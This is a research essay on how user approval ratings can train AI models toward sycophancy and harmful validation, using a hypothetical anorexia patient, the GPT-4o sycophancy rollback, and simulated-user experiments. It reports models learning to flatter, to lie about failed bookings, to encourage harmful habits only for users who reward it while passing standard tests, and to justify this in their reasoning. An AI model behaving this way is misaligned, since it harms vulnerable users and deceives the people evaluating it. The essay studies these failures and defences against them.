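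This is better than the thumbs-up data alone would suggest, perhaps because the reward model had also been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness. But the reward model gave no dependable protection, and on some prompts it scored a risky reply above a safer one. A flat average can also hide opposite effects like those Shapira and colleagues found. The reward model might score risky replies higher in the conversations where users most want them. The test prompts were also synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in ordinary use.

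### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings probably helped make an assistant worse. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of the update. During training, OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked good when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they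 weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Adding a signal can reduce another signal's influence without changing the scores it gives. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main signal, the honest reply wins by 0.25. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.5. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

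#### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

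The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured success by thumbs ratings, choices between replies and how much people used the model. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, it would also do well on a test that rewarded approval. A developer would have the same problem if they trained a model on ratings like Ruth's and then checked it by asking similar users whether they liked it.

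After the update had reached everyone, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback seems to have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

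#### How much to blame the ratings

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later, more cautious account says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and likely amplified the shift, but calls this an early assessment. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison in which only the thumbs signal was removed. The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

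It also doesn't show that a developer would notice if a model praised restriction only to people like Ruth. The GPT-4o update affected so many conversations that ordinary users could see the change within days. In the worked example, training on a reward model that uses cues produces an assistant that often validates restriction with vulnerable users but rarely with anyone else. Few people would see that behaviour, and many of those who did would like it.

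### The preference nobody in these studies measured

None of these studies asked people with diagnosed anorexia to compare a harmful reply with a careful reply to the same message and say which they preferred. In the worked example, training makes praise for restriction more common among vulnerable users only if more than half of them prefer it, and the existing evidence doesn't show whether more than half do. Flattering replies appeal to people in general, and patients' accounts of anorexia suggest that many would enjoy praise for their discipline. But the TikTok data suggest that ill and healthy people may differ much less in what they deliberately approve of than in what they view.

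The percentage may depend on the kind of message. When Ruth asks for congratulations, she might strongly prefer a reply that praises her. The woman in Choi and colleagues' trial wrote about the stress of limiting what she ate, and she might have preferred a reply that took the stress seriously if the chatbot had offered one. A useful measurement would need to cover both kinds of message, because a reward model learns from both.

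## Experiments that trained models on users who reward harm

Nobody has measured how strongly users like Ruth prefer praise for restriction, but researchers can assume such a preference and study how training on it affects a model. Williams and colleagues did this in November 2024, in the first close test of whether user approval can teach an assistant to encourage self-destructive behaviour. They simulated the users because repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

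### Simulated users and repeated training

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The researchers tried it in four settings. As a booking assistant, it relied on a reservation system that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. As an adviser, it talked to people unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In political conversations, it answered questions that revealed the user's views. As a therapy chatbot, it talked to people tempted to continue a harmful habit.

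The therapy setting most resembles Ruth's evening. It covered twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, violence and overeating, but not restriction. Each conversation began with notes on the user's history, thoughts and character, followed by a message about what they wanted to do. The chatbot replied once. Another copy of Llama, instructed on what the user wanted to hear, then rated the reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. Some overspenders, for example, wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while others wanted it to advise against overspending. The researchers call users of the first kind "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply can win their approval.

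To imitate thumbs buttons, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels, generated new conversations with it, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

The training method was a version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). KTO needs only one reply and a good or bad label, so it could use Ruth's thumbs-up as it stands. It also skips the reward model, so the labels adjust the assistant directly. For each rated reply, the program calculates

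r = log(probability of the reply now / probability under a frozen copy of the model)

This is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The program then gives the reply a value, which *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out in essentially this form:

value of a thumbs-up reply = a × σ(β(r − z))

value of a thumbs-down reply = b × σ(β(z − r))

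Here σ is the logistic function, and z is a baseline that measures how far the whole model has drifted from the frozen copy. β controls how quickly the value levels off, while a and b control how much good and bad labels count. The model is trained to raise these values, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Once a reply is far more likely than it used to be, the curve is nearly flat, so another thumbs-up has little effect.

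The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In KTO, z is the reference point, and a developer can make examples labeled bad count for more than those labeled good. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat a standard pairwise method on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

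Williams and colleagues don't think KTO itself causes the problem. In early experiments, they got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, by training the model to imitate only its highest-rated replies.

### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the therapy chatbot almost never encouraged a harmful habit. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, it began encouraging such habits within a few rounds, and its replies became more extreme as training continued. It stopped mentioning consequences and sometimes praised plans involving theft or drugs. In the other settings, the model learned to falsely claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the risks of a harmful choice, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

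The researchers then made most therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. In a demonstration, the reply switched from discouraging the habit to encouraging it when the researchers changed the character traits in the notes and kept the user's history and message almost identical.

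The experiment's method of selecting labels may have given the 2% extra influence. The published pseudocode ranks all the conversations in a round together, and only the top 6.25% of conversations received thumbs-up labels. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of those labels. Real ratings could be skewed in the same way if vulnerable users are unusually pleased by replies that support their illness, but the simulation can't show whether they are.

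In these experiments, the notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This might seem to give the answer away, so the researchers tried other versions, with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- With no notes but clear hints in the message, the model learned to target vulnerable users faster than before.
- With only faint hints, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
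- When the only difference was a fondness for red or blue, it learned to target the users who liked red.
- When the opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies to 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" slowed the model down by making it more careful. So an assistant could learn to treat Ruth differently without being given her diagnosis. It could use any detail that tends to accompany approval, and a request for congratulations on eating less is a much more natural clue than a favourite colour. The last version also suggests that mistakes would expose other people to replies they wouldn't have rewarded.

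Standard tests barely detected the change. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes a quiz answer to suit the user, or judges a poem more favorably because the user likes it. A model that misbehaves only with people who describe a harmful habit is unlikely to fail them.

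The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to reason in writing before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, for example by helping them keep a job or feel worthy. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts. These examples come from a prompt that pressed the model to keep justifying its goals, and written reasoning may not reveal what produces a reply. But *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) used a similar training recipe on five tasks and found that self-justifying reasoning increased in all of them, including choices unrelated to safety.

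### Two partial remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of harmless behaviour into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them could think the problem was under control. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to behave well in general while still encouraging the users who rewarded it.

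Their second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations but labelling them thumbs-down. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

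In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. This could happen because vulnerable users may give the highest ratings to replies that only just pass the filter. Each round of training would then push the model a little further toward harmful replies.

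In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions included a warning that hiding an error could be deceptive. If the same happened with Ruth, a filter might remove congratulations for eating less but leave admiring remarks about her self-control, which she might like nearly as much.

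### Larger models, other methods and real people

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) carried out the closest replication in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in modified versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users rewarded harm. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies were to those users than to the others.

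Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72). The political result depended heavily on individual models.

To explain the reversal, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy setting. The therapy chatbot had instructions to act as a therapist and notes that explicitly described the user as vulnerable. The advice chatbot was told only to be helpful and friendly, and vulnerable users stood out only because they sought validation more strongly in their messages. Giving the advice chatbot a therapist's role removed the link between model size and exploitation. When the researchers also added the notes and removed the difference in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. The larger models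 seemed to respond more cautiously to explicit signs of vulnerability, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting implicit ones.

The advice setting probably matches Ruth's case better, since she is talking to a general assistant and openly seeking validation. In one published example that is especially close to hers, a 23-year-old considers taking up a harmful habit to stay thin, and a trained model with 8 billion parameters calls the idea smart and urges the user to go ahead.

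The replication also gives some evidence that safety training helps. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest safety-trained models, while safety-trained 7-billion-parameter models showed little or no harmful exploitation. The protection may depend on the training method, however. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what the model already tends to write. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, could pick out a rare harmful reply from a whole round of conversations.

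Harmless replies could also earn approval. In the therapy and advice settings, simulated ratings from vulnerable users were higher for replies that asked questions and lower for replies that refused, stressed caution or referred the user to a professional. A careful reply to Ruth might therefore earn a higher rating if it showed more curiosity about her day and sounded less like a warning.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is one of the few studies to check results from simulated users against real people. El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons they highlight. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts remained rare, rising from 1.6% to 1.9% in one model and from 1.0% to 1.4% in the other. When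 real people compared sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Approval from simulated users can therefore carry over to people, at least modestly, but this was tested only on sales pitches, which are far removed from conversations with someone who has a disorder such as anorexia.

Current assistants are also trained on written principles, but the 2024 experiments didn't test this training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were disguised in a particular way. Halfway through this second stage, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for a version that hadn't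 been trained on the rules. By the end, the two rates were about the same.

The rules affected the model's reasoning more than its behaviour. Reasoning that its rules didn't apply preceded 92% of the rule-trained model's harmful answers, compared with 34% of the other version's. The rate of harmful answers still reached 65% when Khursheed and colleagues continued to reward rule-following on some other requests. The reward came from a program designed to favour harmful answers, so this is a harsher test than a small share of misguided ratings would be. But it shows that written principles alone may not withstand a reward that consistently conflicts with them.

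In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training. On a test of whether models flatter and validate people who ask for advice, scores rose from 41–53% to roughly 75–84% before preference training began. Preference training then changed those scores by at most four percentage points. Across three tests, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

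These models learned from published preference datasets rather than live user ratings, and average scores can miss behaviour aimed at a small group. The result still matters for Ruth because an assistant might have learned to validate her before any user rated it. If so, removing user ratings would leave much of the problem in place, and training on them would have more harmful behaviour to amplify.

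### How well the simulation fits anorexia

The simulated users' ratings fit Ruth better than the label "gullible" does, since she may understand the dangers of restriction and value it anyway. Deception wasn't needed to get the rating model's approval, because its instructions already specified that the user wanted encouragement. The experiments with other clues also show that users didn't have to be gullible for the model to target them.

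The simulated users were much less ambivalent than most people with anorexia. An overspender who wanted affirmation wanted it in every conversation, while other overspenders wanted the opposite, so the model had an unusually clear contrast to learn. Feedback from someone whose wishes change from day to day would be a weaker signal, unless the wording of her messages revealed which reply she wanted. In that case, the model could learn to give her whichever reply she wanted at the time, including praise for restricting her eating.

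The instructions to the rating model also stated that users hated refusals and scripted-sounding replies. This assumption is plausible, but it builds in a preference for encouragement over a stock warning. The bias matters less when the alternative to encouragement is a warm, specific reply that takes the user's distress seriously. A real assistant would also learn from paid raters and safety models, which should weaken the influence of user ratings.

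These experiments don't show how closely the simulated ratings match those of real patients. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users tended to be too polite. When the researchers told them to be less polite, 11 of 18 test tasks moved to a different difficulty category, so small changes in instructions can matter. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses more clinically detailed simulated users, with specified mental-health traits and intentions, but to test chatbots rather than to supply training rewards.

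Other differences could make the effect stronger in anorexia. People's belief in the benefits of the illness seems stable over weeks, so their approval may be consistent enough for a model to learn from. An assistant that remembers past conversations would also have more clues about the user than one message provides. Praise for eating less can look harmless to an outsider, whereas encouragement to steal or take drugs usually doesn't. Similarly, the model Williams and colleagues used to measure harm didn't count encouragement to overeat as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible.

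## Filtering out approved but harmful replies

If Ruth's thumbs-up would teach an assistant the wrong lesson, the developer can remove it before training. To do this for millions of conversations, the developer has to decide what counts as harm, recognise signs that a user is vulnerable, judge the reply, and then either drop the conversation or keep it as an example of what not to do. Errors can occur at every step. Other AI models have to do most of this work, because nobody could read that many conversations. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, such filters often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

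### What counts as harm

The easiest option is an existing moderation tool, which sorts text into categories such as violence or hate. Many of these tools treat eating disorders as a kind of self-harm. One of OpenAI's labels covers content that encourages or explains how to commit acts of self-harm, such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Microsoft defines self-harm content as language about physical actions meant to injure or kill oneself, and includes eating disorders in that category.

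The praise Ruth received could easily pass both. She doesn't intend to hurt herself and sees what she is doing as discipline. The reply contains no instructions and doesn't have to mention an illness.

Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, worked out a more specific definition by interviewing 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who know eating disorders well. They sorted the risks these experts described into seven categories:

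- general advice on diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviours
- help with hiding symptoms
- "thinspiration", meaning content that presents thinness or weight loss as something to aspire to
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself, including through comparison with others
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow or stereotyped views of who gets eating disorders

A self-harm label covers encouragement of disordered behaviours and perhaps help with hiding symptoms. It would miss most of the rest, which usually involve no act that anyone would call self-harm. Winecoff and Klyman point to an early safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, which had a category for eating disorders but explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors.

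One of their experts, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, had helped build a chatbot with prewritten replies, meant to prevent eating disorders. It asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and responded warmly to whatever they wrote. Its replies would have looked kind on their own, but clinicians who read the conversations found that some users had named a sign of how thin they were, so the team changed the design.

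A wider definition of harm also filters out more harmless replies, because most general advice on diet and health is harmless. Another of the experts, Brittany Matheson, observed that a doughnut might be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. The experts also disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. A developer who follows the strictest of them will discard a lot of ordinary help.

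Developers have more specific tools than a self-harm label. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written policies that a safety model can apply, including a separate one on harmful body ideals and behaviours. The policies work on stored text as well as live conversations, so a developer could apply them to a log of rated replies. OpenAI warns that unclear definitions can leave gaps in protection or make filtering too broad.

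### Recognising who is vulnerable

Since the same advice can help one person and harm another, the filter also has to detect signs that a user is vulnerable. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants do this. Three open models, Gemma, GLM and Qwen, were given 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum. Each model answered every question first without a user profile and then with 16 versions of a short invented one. The profiles varied in race, gender and body mass index (weight relative to height), and 70% of them also stated that the user had an eating disorder or was struggling with one.

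A Claude model graded each reply as low, medium or high risk in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories. Low risk earned two points, medium risk one and high risk none. The safety score was the percentage of the 14 available points that the reply earned.

High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. The questions often contained forum jargon and other hints, but the models frequently failed to act on them. When the profile stated the user's vulnerability, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points. Improving by one level in one category is worth about seven points, so this gain is roughly equal to a one-level improvement in one or two categories.

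Body size made a larger difference. When users asked the same question, replies to those with a low body mass index scored about 15 points safer than replies to those with a high one in Gemma and GLM, and 25 points safer in Qwen. Women also got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but those gaps were generally below five points.

Some extra caution toward underweight users is reasonable, because further weight loss is more immediately dangerous for them. But a gap this large is hard to justify when every question came from an eating disorder forum. People in larger bodies can have severe restrictive disorders too. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that advice to lose weight lets someone like her go "undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years". The true gap might be even wider, because the model that graded the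 replies was also given the profiles. If it was biased by the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin people, it would have graded risky replies to everyone else too leniently.

Wang and colleagues tested assistants, not filters, but a filter is usually a similar language model reading the same conversation, so it could well have the same blind spot. It would then remove harmful replies that thin patients approved and keep those that heavier patients approved. An assistant trained on what remained might be careful with Ruth but keep congratulating a heavier woman with the same illness.

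Users can also hide their vulnerability or describe it in ways that models recognise less well. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on 11,712 prompts, each pairing a statement about the user with a request about food. Some statements disclosed an eating disorder, while in others the user claimed to be a doctor or to be asking for a friend. Llama refused 82% of prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa but only 41% of those mentioning binge-eating disorder. Qwen answered about 94% of prompts that claimed a doctor's authority, roughly twice its rate for prompts without a cover story, while Gemma refused nearly all of them. A refusal isn't always the best reply, but these differences show how much a model's recognition of vulnerability can depend on the exact words.

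### Judging the reply

A clinician on Pucci and colleagues' team reviewed 268 of the replies. The clinician judged all 60 full refusals safe, but judged 115 of the 208 replies that gave advice (55%) unsafe.

The paper's headline figure of 68.2% unsafe replies in risky contexts covers only one model, Qwen, in cases where the user's statement and the request were both risky (15 of 22 replies). Qwen did worse when the statement was risky but the request was ordinary, with 21 of 23 replies unsafe (91.3%). Gemma gave no unsafe replies in either situation, mostly because it refused. The groups are tiny and the models old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants.

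Someone with anorexia might ask whether she can eat butter. People with eating disorders may seek this kind of permission repeatedly, and a direct answer, even a balanced one, can keep the habit going. A filter that looked for dangerous requests would not flag the exchange, because the question sounds trivial.

Superficial features of the reply are not a better guide. Some replies opened with a warning and a recommendation to see a specialist, then gave unsafe advice, so a filter that accepted any reply with a warning would keep them. Pucci and colleagues also searched for words associated with diet culture and restriction, including "fresh", "grilled" and "spinach". Matches were very common even when neither the user's statement nor the request was risky, so dropping every match would remove most of the recipes.

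The same team wrote a simple program to detect refusals, and it agreed with human labels on 267 of the 268 replies. They had developed it on those replies, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. Detecting refusals is also fairly simple, and much easier than judging whether a model's advice was harmful.

For the harder question, Wang and colleagues relied on the Claude model and checked it against a clinician. The clinician graded the three models' replies to 30 of the forum questions in all seven categories, which produced 628 usable grades. The two graders' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.77. This statistic is

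κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, if each grader kept their own overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. In the version used here, confusing low with high counts four times as much as confusing neighbouring levels. A kappa of 0.77 means that the graders disagreed 23% as much as they would have by chance, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

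However, the model tended to err in an unhelpful direction, rating risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. In cases involving help with hiding symptoms, it rated risk too low 25% of the time.

The 18% is a share of all grades, including those for harmless replies, not the share of harmful replies that a filter would miss. The model underrated the risk in about 113 grades, and the clinician must have marked all of them medium or high. If the clinician gave 300 medium or high grades in total, the model underrated 38% of them. But some of the errors were presumably high risks that the model rated medium, and a filter that dropped both levels would still catch those. So the miss rate could be well above or below 18%.

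The comparison also depends on a single clinician, who saw only the replies, while the model was given the questions too. A reply like the one Ruth got, "That took real willpower, well done", looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what she did. The missing questions may help explain why agreement was weaker for help with hiding symptoms (0.62), where the harm depends on what the user was trying to hide.

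The choice of category also matters. Under Wang and colleagues' rules on encouraging disordered behaviours, a reply is high risk only if it gives practical guidance, which Ruth's praise does not. The praise is high risk under their rules on thinspiration, which cover any reply that presents restriction as a success. A developer who borrowed only the first set of rules, which sounds more relevant, could let the praise through.

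### What gets past the filter

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has collected 1,000 approved replies from conversations in which users invite praise for eating less, and 400 of the replies are harmful. A filter catches 75% of the harmful replies and wrongly drops 7% of the others.

The filter removes 300 of the 400 harmful replies and 42 of the 600 harmless ones. Of the 658 replies that remain, 100 (15%) are harmful, down from 40%.

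A stricter filter might remove 90% of the harmful replies and 20% of the harmless ones. It would wrongly drop 120 harmless replies and leave 520 replies, of which 40 (8%) would be harmful. This looks worthwhile if the developer has plenty of other harmless examples.

An average catch rate can hide a bias like the one Wang and colleagues found. Suppose half of the 400 harmful replies went to thin users and half to heavier users, and the original filter catches 90% of those sent to thin users but only 60% of those sent to heavier users. It still catches 75% overall, but 80 of the 100 harmful replies it misses went to heavier users. A developer should measure a filter's misses separately for different kinds of users.

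### Dropping an example or reversing it

Removing a harmful approval takes away one reason for the assistant to treat the reply as good, but it doesn't teach the assistant that the reply was bad. The remaining ratings can still favour the praise.

Suppose that vulnerable users rate 100 replies that praise them for eating less and 100 careful replies. They approve of 80 of the praising replies and 20 of the careful ones, the same split as in the earlier worked example. A reward model trained on single ratings learns roughly the approval rate for each kind. The filter again catches 75% of the replies it is meant to catch.

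| What the developer does | Thumbs-up for praise | Thumbs-down for praise | Share of praise approved | Share of careful replies approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Drops praise whatever its rating | 20 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Drops only approved praise | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Changes approvals of praise to thumbs-down | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

Dropping harmful replies regardless of their rating achieves little here, because it removes approvals and disapprovals in equal proportion and the reward model learns the same preference from fewer examples. Dropping only the approved ones works better, but the praise still has an approval rate of 50%, compared with 20% for the careful reply. The filter would have to remove 75 of the 80 approvals, or 94%, to make the two rates equal.

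Praise stays ahead partly because the log still contains 80 thumbs-down ratings of careful replies. A filter for approved but harmful replies leaves all of these in, so the assistant learns that users dislike caution. The developer could remove them too, but some careful replies deserve their thumbs-down, so someone would also have to judge the quality of each one.

Changing the label to thumbs-down has a stronger effect and makes the two kinds of reply equal in this example. It also makes the filter's mistakes more harmful, because wrongly reversing a label trains the assistant away from a good reply, while wrongly dropping the reply only loses one example. It is probably safer to reverse labels only in clear cases, such as praise for restriction, and to drop the doubtful ones.

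### Losing conversations about recovery

The conversations a filter wrongly drops are unlikely to be a random selection. People in recovery write about food, weight, guilt and relapse in much the same way as people who aren't trying to recover. In the first example, suppose 60 of the 600 harmless replies were about recovery. If the filter wrongly dropped 30 of those and only 12 of the other 540, it would still drop 7% of the harmless replies overall, but it would remove half of the recovery conversations.

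Social media companies have had this problem for years. Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, interviewed 20 people with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation. Andrea had used her posts as a diary. Early in recovery, she reread them and saw that she was having fewer obsessive thoughts. Grace was trying to regain weight and posted a selfie, which Instagram removed because she looked too thin. She felt ashamed and "unworthy to be seen". Others lost friends who understood them. After Tumblr deleted Dani's blog, Dani found new communities but became afraid to talk to people there.

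Feuston and colleagues chose people because moderators had removed their content, so the interviews don't show how often removal goes wrong. Filtering training data is also gentler, since it doesn't delete anyone's diary. But later users may find that the assistant handles a relapse or a difficult meal clumsily because it learned from so few good examples. This harms each person less than losing a photo would, but it is harder to notice.

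A developer could have people check the recovery conversations that the filter flags before dropping any. This would save many good examples, but strangers would read some of the most private conversations in the log.

### Inferring who is ill

The recognition step also raises a privacy problem. If a filter marks Ruth's account as "probable eating disorder", the company has created health information that she may never have given it. The label could leak, or another team could use it. Winecoff and Klyman cite interviews in which people with histories of disordered eating described weight-loss advertisements that seemed to follow them around the internet. A company that kept a list of such users would have to keep it out of its advertising system.

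Most of the labels would probably also be wrong. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a detector finds 75% of them but also flags 7% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 1,500 and wrongly flag 6,860, so 82% of the flagged users wouldn't be vulnerable.

Better detection could make the privacy problem worse. Winecoff and Klyman point out that some harms build up over many exchanges that each look harmless, as when an assistant keeps echoing a user's low opinion of herself. To find such patterns, a company would have to store more data about each user for longer.

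The best answer to this objection is that a filter can judge the assistant's words without labelling the person. Wang and colleagues instructed their grading model to evaluate the assistant's behaviour and never the user's. A developer can likewise ask whether a reply congratulates someone for eating less than the day before. The answer does not depend on who Ruth is. Filtering out all such praise will also discard some healthy dieters' ratings, but the assistant can still learn to help them from other conversations.

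This approach works well for praise and less well for general advice, where the harm depends on who is reading. Under Wang and colleagues' rules for general advice, the grader should not assume an eating disorder when the user has shown no sign of one, and should be stricter when they have. So the filter still has to use cues in the conversation, but it doesn't have to save a conclusion about the person. The developer could record only whether the conversation stays in the training data, and delete the reasons.

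If a developer deleted everything, it could not check later which users the filter had missed. It could still partly test the filter for bias by using invented conversations, which would not require anyone's health information. Following Wang and colleagues' design, the developer could write pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's body size, gender or race, and check whether the filter classifies both the same way. However, invented users may give clearer cues than real ones.

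### No example of a good answer

Even a perfect filter would not supply a better reply in place of the one it removes. Ruth's log contains a request for congratulations and a reply that congratulated her. Once the filter removes that reply, the log has no example of what the assistant should have written.

The reward model will still score the assistant's reply to the next person like Ruth, based on the most similar examples it has. Many of these will be conversations in which someone finished a run, kept to a study plan or resisted a cigarette, and gave a thumbs-up to warm praise for their willpower. Those ratings are sound and should be kept, but they could teach the reward model to give high scores to the kind of reply the filter was meant to remove.

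Alternatively, the assistant might learn to refuse. Pucci and colleagues' clinician reviewed 136 replies to users who had disclosed an eating disorder or used a cover story, and 59 of those replies (43%) were full refusals. If a developer had kept only the 81 safe replies, 73% of them would have been refusals. User ratings would discourage this, since people tend to dislike being refused. But a developer who selects only for safety may still end up with an assistant that turns vulnerable people away.

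The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted didn't want that either. They thought a factsheet may not be enough, especially for someone who is isolated and looking for validation. They thought some reflective conversation could help. Savannah Erwin, a researcher whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, gave an example. When a patient demands to know why she needs to eat a certain amount, clinicians avoid arguing about the number and respond to her uncertainty about how to nourish herself. A filter can't produce an answer like that, so someone has to write it or choose it as the better of two replies.

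## Reweighting user feedback by time, signal and context

A developer can keep Ruth's thumbs-up but change how much it counts. Its weight could depend on when she gives it, what other signals the developer combines with it, or which conversation it comes from. Waiting for a later rating assumes that she will see the reply differently by then. Adding other signals assumes that they contain information that her approval lacks. Weighting by context assumes that the developer can tell which conversations produce misleading approval.

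### Ratings after the consequences

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so an assistant can earn approval by making them too optimistic. To remedy this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested showing raters the outcome before asking for their rating in *RLHS*. They simulated the outcomes because real ones take time and can hurt people.

Their main test simulated an online shop. A larger language model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, who asked a chatbot about three products and then decided whether to buy one. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. The larger model also simulated what the customer discovered after buying, and chose which of two such conversations had given better service. The researchers trained some chatbots on choices made before the simulated outcome and others on choices made after it.

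The chatbots that learned from immediate feedback began to claim that products had features they lacked. In one experiment, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility, which measures how well the purchase served the customer, fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. With a much weaker simulator, utility still reached 0.12. The method works because the chatbot can raise the customer's hopes but can't change the simulated outcome.

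Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use one of two trained chatbots with pre-generated replies. Participants rated their satisfaction, and those who had bought something learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
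|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one.

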